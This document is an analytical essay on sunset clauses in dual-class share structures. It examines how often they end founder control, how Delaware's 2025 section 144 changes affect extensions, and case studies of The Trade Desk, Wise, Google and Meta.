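Minerva describes fixed dates and dilution thresholds as the most effective triggers because controllers cannot avoid them. The evidence supports this for fixed dates, but much less for thresholds. Kim and Michaely examined 373 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1994 and 2015, of which 247 had at least one sunset clause. Transfer clauses were the most common, appearing at 212 companies, followed by ownership thresholds at 86. Only 6.4% of the 373 had a fixed date.

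| Clause | Companies | Later unified their shares | Unified because of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer or ownership threshold | 224 | 37 | 8 |
| Fixed date that had already passed | 17 | 12 | 9 |

Transfer and ownership clauses ended the dual-class structure at 3.6% of the companies that had such clauses. Of these companies, 16.5% unified their share classes, only slightly more than the 15% average for the whole sample. Kim and Michaely therefore call the clauses almost ineffective.

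That verdict is fair if the purpose of a clause is to end control as a company matures. But a transfer clause has a narrower purpose, and a founder who keeps the shares has broken no promise. Some of the companies had also been public for only a few years when Kim and Michaely counted them, so their clauses had had little time to take effect.

Fixed-date clauses ended the dual-class structure at nine of 17 companies, or 53%. Three more companies unified for other reasons, which brings the total to 12, or 71%. The other five left the stock market before their date, most of them presumably because someone bought them. Every company that remained listed had unified by its date.

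Seventeen companies are too few to establish a general rate, and founders who accept a fixed date may care less about keeping control. Still, the gap between fixed dates and the other clauses is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

Winden lists all 25 companies in the survey that had fixed dates and the length of each term. The table below groups them by outcome, or by original date if the survey came too early to record an outcome. It also includes three companies not on Winden's list. Berger and colleagues report that EVO Payments' sunset clause took effect, and the founders of The Trade Desk and of Wise, a British payments company, obtained extensions.

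| Outcome | Companies (year of listing, original term) |
|---|---|
| Converted on the date | Rockwell Automation (1987, 10 years), Texas Roadhouse (2004, 5 years), MaxLinear (2010, 7 years), Groupon (2011, 5 years) |
| Converted early | Yelp (2012, 7 years) |
| Bought before the date | Kayak (2012, 7 years) |
| Clause took effect | EVO Payments |
| Extended | The Trade Desk, Wise |
| Original date between 2018 and 2026, after the survey | Re/Max, RingCentral, ACM Research, Mindbody, MuleSoft, Apptio, Twilio, Veeva, Castlight Health, Pure Storage |
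| Original date after 2026 | Alteryx, Fitbit, Hamilton Lane, Okta, Stitch Fix, Altair, Workday, Nutanix |
| Date depends on a condition | Ironwood (2018 or 2038) |

Several of these companies have changed hands since the survey, so a clause's original date does not show whether it took effect. Google, for example, completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021, six years before Fitbit's clause was due to apply.

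None of these surveys tracks every clause to its end, so any overall success rate is unreliable. Excluding Ironwood, 16 of Winden's 25 original dates fell in or before 2026. Five of those companies converted on time or early, and a sixth, Kayak, was acquired. The other ten companies' dates came too late for the survey. From Winden's data alone, the success rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all ten kept their supervoting shares or found a buyer first, to 94%, if all ten converted.

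The cases missing from Winden's survey are probably not typical. Winden mostly left out companies that were no longer listed, because their charters were harder to find, so the survey includes too few that were acquired before founder control was due to end. Counting only the companies still listed makes fixed dates look more successful than they are. News coverage may make them look less successful, since an extension can lead to a lawsuit while a conversion on schedule may produce only a short regulatory filing. Adding a few well-known extensions to Winden's list would therefore not produce a meaningful percentage.

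### Unifications without a clause

Most companies that unify their dual-class shares do not seem to do so because of a sunset clause. Kim and colleagues found that about 350 (30%) of the roughly 1,150 US companies that had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022 later unified them. They do not give a total for unifications caused by a clause, but they note that shareholders of both classes typically approve a unification, and an automatic conversion would need no such vote.

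Clauses account for roughly 30% of the 56 unifications in Kim and Michaely's smaller sample. Eight resulted from transfer or ownership clauses and nine from fixed dates, while the other 39 were apparently voluntary or had some other cause. The proportion due to clauses is probably lower among the 350, because that group includes many companies from decades when fixed dates were very rare.

Controllers who give up their votes voluntarily are sometimes paid to do so. When the electrical equipment maker Hubbell unified its shares in 2015, holders of the supervoting class received $200 million. When Forest City unified its shares in 2017, holders of its supervoting class received 31% more shares than they gave up. In both cases the company paid, so ordinary shareholders bore part of the cost. The payment ended the family's control of Forest City. The company also had a sunset clause, but its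 threshold was below 1%, so it was never likely to end that control.

An automatic conversion involves no such payment, so a clause that takes effect saves the other shareholders money at the time. They may, however, have paid for the clause earlier through a higher share price at the listing.

### Objections to compulsory time limits

If fixed dates work better than other triggers, regulators or stock exchanges could require them. Nasdaq proposed a ten-year limit on dual-class structures in 1985 but never adopted it. The Council of Institutional Investors renewed the idea in 2018, requesting a seven-year limit. The council's proposal, *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, 2018), would have applied only to future listings, so it would not have affected companies such as Facebook and Google.

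Cremers and colleagues' valuation results give some support to Fisch and Solomon's objection that any single date is arbitrary, because the age at which the discount appeared varied from one check to another. Companies also need different amounts of time. A drug company may still be waiting for its first approved product after seven years, while a restaurant chain may have proved its idea in three.

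Fisch and Solomon also warn of moral hazard. A founder about to lose control has a reason to use it while it lasts, for instance by approving a favourable deal with another company they own. Kim and Michaely, who support fixed dates, share this concern and warn that such costs could rise sharply as the date approaches. There is no good measure of how often this happens. The five companies in their sample that left the market early might include some whose founders sold while they could still control the terms, but they might equally include ordinary takeovers.

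In *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), Bernard Sharfman, another legal scholar, argues against compulsory time limits because founders and investors should be free to agree on the terms that suit each company. Investors who dislike permanent control can refuse to buy the shares or offer less for them. A compulsory limit might also deter some founders from listing, a possibility that Kim and Michaely acknowledge.

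Where ordinary and supervoting shares both trade, the ordinary ones usually sell for 3% to 5% less. Winden argues that investors who bought at that discount and later demand equal votes are asking for something they have not paid for. This is a reasonable argument against imposing a time limit on companies that are already public, but it doesn't apply to a clause that was in the charter from the start, because investors could take the date into account when they bought.

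Kim and Michaely's alternative to a fixed date is a vote of outside shareholders every seven years, which partly addresses these objections. The date when control ends would be less arbitrary, because shareholders could give a founder more time if the founder's plan still needed it. The vote might also reduce moral hazard, since a founder who hoped to win would have a reason to behave well as it approached.

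The effect on the founder's effort is less certain. In Kim and colleagues' model, the founder works harder when more years of secure control lie ahead. Let *Bₙ* be the discounted value of everything the founder can divert in the first *n* years, per unit of effort, and let *p* be the founder's estimate of the chance of winning each vote. The founder then expects to divert

B₇ + p(B₁₄ − B₇) + p²(B₂₁ − B₁₄) + …

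With the illustrative values used earlier, B₇ is 0.31, B₁₄ is 0.84 and B₂₁ is 1.32. If the founder has an even chance of winning each vote, the sum is about 0.77. The founder would then put in 5.8% more effort than one with no secure control, compared with 2.4% more under a fixed seven-year limit and 20% more under permanent control. On these figures, a vote recovers only a modest part of the lost incentive.

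If shareholders dismissed the founder at the first opportunity, as they do in the model, a vote would have the same effect as ending founder control on a fixed date. A vote is more useful if the founder still has something to contribute and shareholders can see it. The prospect of the next vote would then also encourage the founder's effort in later years, which the model leaves out.

A vote also brings back some of the pressure that founder control was supposed to remove, especially in a bad year. Founders might delay risky spending until after the vote. A longer interval between votes would reduce this problem, but outside shareholders would have to wait longer to remove a founder whose plan had failed.

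## Who must agree before a sunset clause is changed

A sunset clause is part of the company's charter, and the founder whose control it would end often has enough votes to change that charter. Whether anyone else must agree depends mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which in the United States is usually Delaware. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, put Delaware's share of US controlled companies at 76% by number and 92% by market value.

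### Amending the charter

A charter amendment takes two steps under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*). The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. Shareholders then vote, and most changes need a majority of all the votes that could be cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

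Some charters demand more than a majority, typically two thirds, for certain changes. Suppose the founder has a fraction *v* of the votes and the threshold is *q*. The founder then needs a fraction (*q* − *v*)/(1 − *v*) of everyone else's votes. For a company with 100 million shares, where only the founder's carry ten votes each, this gives:

| Founder's shares | Founder's votes | Share of other votes needed for a majority | Share of other votes needed for two thirds |
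|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 71.4% | None | None |
| 15 million | 63.8% | None | 7.8% |
| 10 million | 52.6% | None | 29.6% |
| 5 million | 34.5% | 23.7% | 49.1% |

A two-thirds rule therefore does not restrain a founder with 20% of the equity, and it only slightly restrains one with 15%. It works better against founders who have already sold most of their shares.

A separate vote of the ordinary shareholders would be a much stronger check. Section 242 gives a class of shares its own vote if an amendment would harm that class's "powers, preferences, or special rights", but the courts read those words narrowly. In its 2024 opinion on Fox and Snap, Delaware's supreme court considered amendments that shielded company officers from some lawsuits. It refused holders of non-voting shares a class vote because the right to sue officers was not a special right of their class. Extending founder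 control leaves each ordinary share with its one vote, so on the same reasoning ordinary shareholders probably get no class vote either.

A charter can require public investors to approve any change to its sunset clause. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can remove a charter's requirement for a larger vote only by that same larger vote, so the founder could not first abolish the requirement and then postpone the sunset date. Few companies seem to have adopted such a requirement. Bebchuk and Kastiel reviewed charters with sunset clauses and found that they commonly did not require public investors to approve a change.

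### Entire fairness and the MFW procedure

A change that wins the vote can still fail in court. Delaware courts test directors' decisions first for legal authority and then for fairness. *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (Fioravanti, 2024) cites this principle. The fairness test comes from fiduciary duties, which forbid directors and controllers to use their power over a company to benefit themselves at the other shareholders' expense.

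Under the business judgment rule, a court defers to directors on most decisions if the directors were informed, independent and acting in good faith. Extending a sunset clause gives the controller something the other shareholders do not get, so before 2025 courts reviewed extensions under entire fairness, the strictest Delaware standard, which requires the controller to show that both the process and the terms were fair.

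A controller could avoid that burden by following the MFW procedure. It takes its name from a 2014 case about M&F Worldwide, whose controller was buying out the other shareholders. As Berger and colleagues set it out, the procedure has six conditions:

1. From the outset, the controller makes the transaction depend on approval by both a special committee of directors and a majority of the minority, meaning the shareholders unconnected with the controller.
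2. The committee is independent.
3. It can choose its own advisers and say no definitively.
4. It takes proper care in negotiating a fair price.
5. The minority shareholders have the information they need to vote.
6. Nobody coerces them.

If all six conditions hold, the business judgment rule applies, and the court reviews only how the parties reached the deal, not whether the deal was good. A Delaware judge upheld The Trade Desk's extension on this basis in 2022, though he acknowledged that it might have been a bad bargain for shareholders.

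If a controller skipped a step, the court went back to the entire fairness standard, which suits a buyout better than an extension. In a buyout, experts can estimate what the company is worth and compare that with the offer. Berger and colleagues give three reasons why an extension is harder to judge. Researchers disagree about whether dual-class shares add value at all. The founder usually gives something in return, such as a new end date, which a court must also weigh. The value of control depends on the particular founder and company, so comparisons with other companies help little.

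Studies of unification reach conflicting results, so expert witnesses in a lawsuit could disagree about whether an extension helps or harms shareholders, and by how much. The Trade Desk's committee faced the same difficulty. Its financial adviser listed concessions the committee might seek from the founder but gave no dollar value for any of them, according to the Delaware Courts' 2022 opinion.

A court does not always need to price an extension, however. If shareholders sue before the extension takes effect, a judge who finds it unfair can block it, and the original clause agreed at the listing then applies. Under entire fairness the controller bears the burden of proof, so doubt about the extension's value would count against the controller. A court must price the extension mainly when shareholders seek damages afterwards.

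### What section 144 has required since 2025

On March 25, 2025, Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of the corporation law. The section now covers any act that gives a controller a benefit the other shareholders do not share, such as extending a sunset deadline. Such an act is safe from lawsuits for breach of fiduciary duty if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favour it, or it is fair. Only a transaction that takes the company private still needs both approvals, unless it is fair.

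| | MFW procedure | Section 144 since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Committee and outside shareholders | Committee or outside shareholders |
| When the controller must accept the conditions | At the outset | A committee can start later, and a shareholder vote must be a condition by the time it goes to shareholders |
| Who sits on the committee | Directors whom a court accepts as independent | At least two directors whom the board has judged disinterested |
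| What the committee must be able to do | Negotiate, choose its own advisers and refuse | Negotiate, or oversee the negotiation, and refuse |

Shareholders still vote on the charter amendment under section 242, but the founder's shares count in that vote. A founder with a majority of the votes can now extend control without any outside shareholder's support if two suitable directors agree.

Finding those directors may not be hard. A strong presumption protects a director who meets the stock exchange's tests of independence, and being put on the board by the controller is not by itself evidence of bias. The law firm Potter Anderson, which defended the new law in court for Delaware's governor, notes in *Delaware Corporate Law 2025 Year in Review* that the protection remains even if the board is later found to have been wrong about a committee member's independence. Bebchuk and Kastiel point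 out that a controller can interview as many candidates as it takes to find two who are likely to agree, and can replace them if they do not. They expect controllers to use the new rules to remove sunset clauses.

That forecast may be somewhat too strong, because section 144 still allows shareholders to sue on two grounds. They can ask a court to stop an amendment that violates the company's charter. They can also seek an injunction against measures meant to hinder a takeover or a change in who sits on the board, and an extension of supervoting rights is arguably such a measure. Bebchuk and Kastiel, by contrast, read the law as barring courts from intervening on grounds of fairness once independent directors have approved an extension. It is hard to be confident about which reading is right until a court has ruled on an extension under the new text.

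Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a controller. The statute covers anyone with a majority of the votes, and anyone with at least a third who also manages the business and has power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs only 4.8% of the equity to hold a third of the votes, so most founders who seek an extension will qualify. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the older case law survives for controllers outside this definition. *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) treats their reading as a serious challenge to what most lawyers had assumed.

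Shareholders in nearly a dozen cases argued that the new law was unconstitutional because it took away part of the Court of Chancery's power to correct unfairness. On February 27, 2026, Delaware's supreme court rejected that argument. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) calls the amended section "indisputably the law of Delaware".

Shortly before the change, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) argued in *Control and Its Discontents* that strict review is economically unnecessary outside buyouts and similar deals. That is easier to accept for a contract with another of the founder's companies, for example, than for an extension of founder control. Investors who dislike the contract can press for change later, but an extension removes the date on which they would have gained the votes to do so.

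### Moving to another state

A company can also change its legal home without moving any staff or offices. Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every shareholder to convert directly into a company of another state. Now it needs only a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more.

The wording of that higher bar mattered when The Trade Desk moved to Nevada in 2024. Its charter required two thirds of the votes "to amend or repeal" several of its articles, and the Nevada charter would differ from some of them. But Fioravanti ruled that a simple majority could approve the move, because the charter did not extend the two-thirds rule to conversions. The founder had about 49% of the votes, so he needed roughly 2% of the remaining votes, rather than the 35% or so that a two-thirds rule would have required.

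The protected articles did not include the sunset clause, but by the same reasoning a founder could avoid even a protected one. The founder might convert the company, or merge it into a shell company, and give the new entity a charter with a later sunset date or none. To prevent this, the original charter would have to require the outside shareholders' consent for mergers and conversions as well as amendments.

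The move also changes what shareholders can do afterwards. Nevada law presumes that directors acted properly, and a shareholder who wants damages from them must generally show intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of the law. Since 2025, a controlling shareholder's only duty there has been not to exert undue influence on directors to make them breach their own duties. Texas has a stricter voting rule, which requires two thirds of the votes to amend a charter unless the charter lowers the threshold to a majority. But a 2025 Texas law allows listed companies to bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold a set stake, which can be as high as 3% of the shares, or $3 billion at a company worth $100 billion.

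Competition between the states limits what Delaware can do. De Fontenay writes in *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma* that strict rules drive controllers to other states, while lax ones may reduce the value of the companies that stay. Bebchuk and Kastiel think Delaware is very unlikely to tighten its rules while Texas and Nevada offer looser ones.

Large investors have started to look at these moves more closely. *2026 Policy Updates from Key Investors*, by Kumar, Chang and McGowan, reports that Capital Group used to leave the choice of state to management and now decides case by case. Dodge & Cox will typically oppose a move that materially weakens shareholders' rights. Such policies can block a move if the founder needs many outside votes, but would make little difference if the founder needs only 2% of them.

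### Limits set by exchanges and investors

Some countries limit by law how long a founder's extra votes can last. India's 2019 rules end them five years after the listing. Shareholders can extend them once, by up to five years, but holders of the supervoting shares cannot take part in that vote. Germany's 2023 law sets a limit of ten years, which shareholders can extend by up to ten more if the holders of three quarters of the share capital represented at the meeting agree. Because this majority is measured by capital, not votes, a founder with 20% of the equity and 71% of the votes counts for only 20%. If every shareholder took part, the founder would need the holders of about 69% of the remaining equity to agree.

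In 2021 Britain's stock market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, began admitting dual-class companies to the top tier of the London market on condition that the extra votes ended after five years. In 2024 it dropped the limit for founders and other individuals and set a ten-year limit for institutional holders. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that seven British pension schemes objected to the changes. A legal time limit takes the decision away from the founder, but a government that wants to attract listings can relax it.

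The companies that compile share indexes also have some influence, because many funds buy whatever an index contains. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new dual-class companies from its main US indexes in 2017 and lifted the ban in 2023. MSCI decided against a ban in 2018. The S&P ban gave sunset clauses little protection, because it penalised companies for listing with unequal votes and added no penalty for breaking a promise to end them.

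Proxy advisers, who recommend how shareholders should vote, are stricter. For meetings after February 1, 2026, ISS will generally recommend votes against directors at companies with unequal voting rights, according to Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland in *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*. The update extends this policy to preferred shares, which companies could otherwise use to recreate supervoting rights under another name. It also adds two narrow exceptions, including one for temporary extra votes that help a company pass an uncontroversial item when turnout is low. But the founder's votes can re-elect the directors anyway, and Bebchuk and Kastiel observe that controllers commonly ignore advisory votes against dual-class shares even when most institutions vote that way.

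The Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, whose supporters manage about $4 trillion, wants either a seven-year limit or a vote at least every seven years in which each class of shares must approve the structure separately. The second option would give ordinary shareholders a veto that Delaware law does not. Thomas Bolger of Minerva Analytics suggests requiring approval for an extension from both shareholders as a whole and independent shareholders alone. His version is slightly stricter, because a founder who also owns ordinary shares could vote them in a class vote.

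### Setting the terms of an extension in advance

Berger and colleagues propose that the charter specify, at the IPO, when founder control could continue past its original date, for how long, and who would have to approve. An extension might depend on the company's market value, its earnings, a drug approval, or the founder's continued commitment to the business. An extension that met the charter's terms would not face entire fairness review and could be automatic. Any other extension would still have to go through the full MFW procedure or be proved fair in court.

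Berger, who co-wrote the paper, is a partner at Wilson Sonsini. The law firm represented The Trade Desk's founder, Jeff Green, in negotiating his extension and in the lawsuit that followed, as the paper discloses. Berger was also one of the defence lawyers in the later case about the company's move to Nevada.

Their argument starts from how hard it was to obtain an extension in 2023. Many large institutions oppose dual-class shares as a matter of policy, so outside shareholders might reject an extension that would benefit them. A founder who expects this has reason to ask for fifteen years at the listing when seven would probably be enough. Investors cannot tell which founders will seek more time, so they may pay less for shares in all of their companies. If the terms for an extension were clear, founders could accept an earlier sunset date, and investors could account for a possible extension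 when pricing the shares.

Much depends on the test. A company's market value doubles in ten years if it grows by 7.2% a year, and a rising stock market could produce that growth without any help from the founder. Buying other companies with new shares also raises total market value, whether or not existing shareholders gain. A comparison with similar companies would be better, though Berger and colleagues concede that the right comparison may change over time. All these measures also cover only past results, which may show that founder control was worth having for the first ten years, but shareholders deciding on an extension need to know whether it will be worth having for the next ten.

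The 2025 amendment has weakened the proposal in a way that was not foreseeable when the proposal was written. In 2023, a founder who missed the charter's targets would have needed the approval of outside shareholders or faced strict court review. In Delaware, the same founder can now seek approval from a committee of two directors instead. The charter's terms would bind only if they were the only way to get an extension and the founder could not change them alone. Section 144 still allows lawsuits over breaches of the charter, so terms written that way would be enforceable.

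Goshen and Hamdani argue that courts should defer to the board under the business judgment rule because judges have no reliable model for valuing control. Berger and colleagues object that this leaves the founder too much discretion and that investors would therefore pay less for the shares. Delaware law has since moved most of the way towards Goshen and Hamdani's position, with the committee as the main safeguard.

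Their point about judges is sound, but directors have no better model, and they often owe their seats to the person who wants the extension. Outside shareholders cannot value control precisely either, but they bear the cost of a mistake. That is a reason to give them the decision, even if some would vote no on principle.

For companies that are already public, none of this helps unless the founder agrees to change the charter. Founders of future companies have more reason to offer outside shareholders a veto, because investors who value it should pay more for the shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that investors yet understand these terms well enough to do so.

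## How founders have kept control past the promised end

Some founders have kept control past its promised end by changing the clause that would have ended it. Others have left their charters' conversion rules alone and had the company issue new nonvoting shares, so that they can sell shares without losing control. The Trade Desk changed its clause twice in five years, and outside shareholders had much less say the second time.

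### The Trade Desk's first extension

When The Trade Desk listed in 2016, its Class B shares carried ten votes each and its charter set no end date for them. But they would all convert into ordinary Class A shares if they fell below 10% of the two classes combined.

The company began with 33.4 million Class B shares, held by the founders, managers and venture capital funds. By March 2020 only 5.2 million remained, or 11.2% of the company's 46 million shares. Jeff Green, the co-founder and chief executive, owned nearly all of them and had about 55% of the votes. If holders converted about 566,000 more, the class would fall below the threshold and Green would have roughly a tenth of the votes.

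*City Pension Fund for Firefighters and Police Officers v. The Trade Desk* (Fioravanti, 2022) describes what Green did next, based on a pension fund's lawsuit and the company emails it drew on. Fioravanti ruled before any trial, so he had to accept the fund's factual claims. Green learned in late May 2020 that the threshold was close. Within days he had ordered an end to his regular share sales and asked his co-founder not to sell. He was also willing to lose favourable tax treatment on a sale worth about $39 million if that would help preserve the extra votes. The company's head of investor relations saw a bargaining advantage: "Externally no one knows you want to sell shares."

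Holding on to his shares would not have helped Green keep control for long, because the company kept issuing Class A shares to its staff and expected the Class B shares to fall below 10% by the second quarter of 2021.

The board formed a committee of three directors, and Green agreed to the MFW procedure, which required both the committee and a majority of outside shareholders to approve. The negotiations took less than a month.

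| Term | Green's offer, August 3 | Committee's reply, August 14 | Agreement, August 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Seven years | Five years | Five years |
| Green's removal from office | Board may end the extra votes if it removes him for cause | Extra votes end on his removal as chief executive or president, for any reason | Same as committee's reply |
| Dilution threshold | None | A new one, percentage left open | None |
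| Directors elected by Class A shareholders | None | Some, number left open | One on a board of up to eight, two on a larger board |

Centerview, the committee's financial adviser, had warned that governance changes might not be enough to win over outside shareholders, because money usually matters more in deals of this kind. The agreement included no payment. One of the new rights let shareholders act in writing without holding a meeting, but only while Green and his affiliates held a majority of the votes, so nobody could use it successfully without his support.

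The fixed date was a more valuable concession. Under the old clause, Green could have kept control as long as the Class B shares remained above 10%, but the new clause would end his control in December 2025 even if he never sold another share. The committee believed he should have control for at least seven to ten years after the listing, and the new date fell nine years after it.

The Trade Desk (2020) announced that each proposal needed two thirds of all the votes and a majority of the outside shareholders. Green had 55% of the votes and needed only about 26% of the rest to reach two thirds, so the outside majority was the harder condition. The company did not have enough support when the meeting opened on December 7, so it adjourned for 15 days to look for more, and then won with 52% of the unaffiliated shares.

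Green soon started selling again. Between December 24 and April 19 he converted 544,139 Class B shares and sold them for $435 million. Even if nobody else had sold and the company had issued no new shares since March 2020, those sales would have reduced the Class B shares to 10.05% of the total. Issuing another 220,000 Class A shares, which would have raised the company's share count by less than half a percent, would then have triggered the old clause. Without the amendment, he almost certainly could not have made these sales and kept control.

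A majority of outside shareholders agreed to replace the 2016 promise, so calling it broken would be too harsh. But they agreed only months before the old clause was due to take effect, and they mainly got a new promise in return.

### Why the court let it stand

The pension fund challenged two parts of the MFW procedure, the independence of the committee and the information shareholders received before voting. It focused on the committee's chair, Lise Buyer. She had earned $175,000 and some share options as a consultant on the company's listing, then $535,558 as a director in 2019 and $408,492 in 2020. Fioravanti did not decide whether this pay compromised her independence. Even if it did, he found no good reason to think she had dominated the other two members.

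The fund also argued that the whole committee had a "controlled mindset", meaning that it served Green without really bargaining. The fund said that no independent director would prolong founder control just as shareholders were about to be rid of it. Fioravanti replied that a director could honestly believe that founder control was good for the company. He took this reasoning from an earlier Delaware case about Facebook's abandoned plan for non-voting shares. He also noted that the fund had not alleged that Green pressured the committee.

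The fund listed six things the company had not told shareholders, including Green's wish to sell and the date by which the company expected the old clause to take effect. Another was that the directors who set Green's pay had considered, four days before the first meeting, giving him options worth up to 5% of the company's equity. Two of those directors also sat on the committee that had negotiated the extension. Berger and colleagues explain that the court held that none of these omissions, alone or together, made the vote uninformed.

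That conclusion is factually doubtful, whatever its legal merits. The amendment had 52% support, so it would have failed if shareholders with a little over 2% of the outside shares had voted the other way. Some might have done so if they had known that the founder asking for more time was waiting to sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of shares.

### The second extension

The Trade Desk moved its legal home to Nevada in 2024, after Fioravanti ruled that the charter's two-thirds rule did not apply to the move. Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* records that the Nevada charter closely followed the old one and left the sunset date unchanged. The move therefore broke no promise, but it made a later change easier to defend, because Nevada law gives shareholders fewer grounds to challenge a controller.

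Shareholders also learned less about why the directors chose to move than about the 2020 extension, when company emails revealed Green's concern about losing control. One shareholder sought directors' emails about the move, but the company did not have to hand them over. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that outcome in 2026, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*.

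In September 2025, three months before its supervoting shares were due to convert, The Trade Desk held a vote on postponing the conversion from December 22, 2025, to December 22, 2035. Boardroom Alpha's *Trade Desk Inc* shows that the same proposal waived jury trials for disputes about the company's internal affairs. Grogan-Fenn criticised combining two very different subjects in one resolution. A special committee of independent directors again supported the extension. Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025) lists the main arguments for the extension as the company's growth, innovation and shareholder returns under its existing structure.

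The extension passed. In 2020 Green had needed a majority of the outside shareholders, but this time his own shares counted and there was no separate vote. He had held about 49% of all votes when the company moved to Nevada. If he had 48.4% in 2025, he needed

(50 − 48.4)/(100 − 48.4) = 3.1%

of everyone else's votes to reach a majority of all votes that shareholders could cast. A two-thirds rule would have raised that to about 35%. The higher bar may well have applied. Nevada's default for amending a charter is a majority, but each of the 2020 changes had needed two thirds, and the Nevada charter closely followed the Delaware one.

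The proposal could have passed even if nearly 97% of the outside votes had been cast against it or not cast, if it needed a simple majority, or nearly 65% if it needed two-thirds. Its approval therefore does not show that most outside shareholders wanted ten more years of founder control.

This broke a promise much more clearly than the first extension did. In 2020 outside shareholders gave up a clause that was about to take effect, and the most important thing they got in return was a fixed date. The company then moved that date without asking them separately, which was lawful as far as is known. The new date falls 19 years after the listing, nearly twice the upper end of the period that the 2020 committee had favoured.

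### Wise

Wise combined an extension of its extra votes with a US listing that many shareholders wanted. It listed in London in July 2021, with supervoting shares due to expire after five years. In June 2025 it proposed moving its main listing to the United States, where it hoped to attract more investors. The same package would extend those votes by ten years, which mainly benefited Kristo Käärmann, its co-founder and chief executive.

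Taavet Hinrikus, the other co-founder, objected to the package. He no longer helped run the company but still owned about 5% of it through his investment firm. He argued that the company should have made the extension clearer, that tying the extension to the listing was unfair, and that shareholders should be able to vote on each question separately.

Wise replied that its voting structure had let it focus on its long-term mission and that keeping it was part of the plan for the US listing. The company did not separate the questions, and shareholders approved the package by a large majority in July 2025. Wise's chair, David Wells, had also served on the Trade Desk committee that negotiated the 2020 extension.

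A vote on a package can succeed even if most shareholders oppose part of it. Suppose a shareholder expects the US listing to raise the value of the shares by 5% and the extension to lower it by 3%. The shareholder should vote for the package, which is worth a net 2%, but against the extension on its own. Wise's large majority is therefore good evidence that shareholders liked the package as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the extension. The jury waiver at The Trade Desk is less of a concern, since few shareholders would have accepted ten more years of founder control to get it.

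Käärmann's extension had broader support than Green's appears to have needed in 2025. Even so, the original five-year commitment was not kept, and shareholders who wanted the US listing and the original end date could not vote for both.

### Selling shares without losing votes

A founder can also keep control without changing the promised end date. The company creates a class of shares with no votes, usually called Class C, and gives every shareholder the same number of them for each share they own. Everyone's fraction of the company and of the votes stays the same at first. The founder can then sell the non-voting shares and keep the voting ones.

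If a founder owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 52.6% of the votes. Selling half of the founder's shares, which convert to one vote each when sold, would reduce that to 34.5%. But if the company first issues one nonvoting Class C share for every existing share, the founder can sell all 10 million of the new shares, which are also half of the founder's stake, and still have 52.6% of the votes.

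If the company issues *k* non-voting shares for each existing share, the founder can sell *k*/(*k* + 1) of their stake without losing any votes. When supervoting shares have ten votes each, the smallest stake that carries a majority of the votes falls from 9.1% to 9.1%/(*k* + 1).

| Class C shares per existing share | Part of the stake the founder can sell without losing votes | Smallest stake that keeps a majority |
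|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.1% |
| 1 (Google; Meta's 2026 plan) | 50% | 4.5% |
| 2 (Facebook's 2016 plan) | 67% | 3.0% |
| 20 (Zuckerberg's first request in 2026) | 95% | 0.4% |

A company can also use Class C shares to pay staff or buy other businesses without diluting the founder's votes, which can weaken a sunset clause that depends on dilution. The Trade Desk's original clause compared Class B shares with the total of Class A and Class B, so issuing Class C shares would not have moved the company closer to the 10% threshold.

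### Google and Facebook

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, announced their plan for Class C shares in 2012. They said openly that they were doing so because routine share awards to staff and purchases of other companies would gradually reduce their voting power. Shareholders sued, and Google settled the case in 2013. In 2014, it issued one Class C share for each existing share.

Google's case is milder than the table suggests because its founders accepted a restriction on selling their nonvoting Class C shares. If they sold any, they generally had to give up an equal number of supervoting shares, although the board could waive this rule. The Class C shares mainly helped the founders by letting Google issue new stock without diluting their voting power. Under the settlement, Google also agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded too far below the voting shares,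 and in 2015 it paid them about $522 million.

Google had never set a date for the end of founder control, so issuing Class C shares broke no sunset promise. But investors could reasonably have expected the founders' power to shrink as the company grew, and the new shares removed much of the reason to expect it. Page and Brin still held just over half the votes a decade after the issue. Berger and colleagues count this as a successful extension of founder control. Berger's law firm represented Google in the negotiations and the lawsuit.

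Facebook proposed a bolder version in 2016, with two Class C shares for each existing share. Mark Zuckerberg had recently pledged to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him give away much of that stock without losing control. During the negotiations, the investor Marc Andreessen, who sat on the committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg, texted him advice on how to deal with the committee.

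Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial. Zuckerberg explained that the company had become so valuable that he could fund his giving by selling ordinary amounts of stock and still keep control for 20 years or more. Facebook had no sunset clause, so the plan did not break one. When Facebook withdrew the plan, shareholders also lost its clauses on Zuckerberg's death or departure.

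### Meta's second attempt

Facebook, now called Meta, returned to the idea of nonvoting shares in October 2026, this time planning to issue one Class C share for each existing share. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta plans nonvoting shares, eyeing more stock sales*, linked the plan to the cost of the company's AI projects. Meta could sell the new shares to raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

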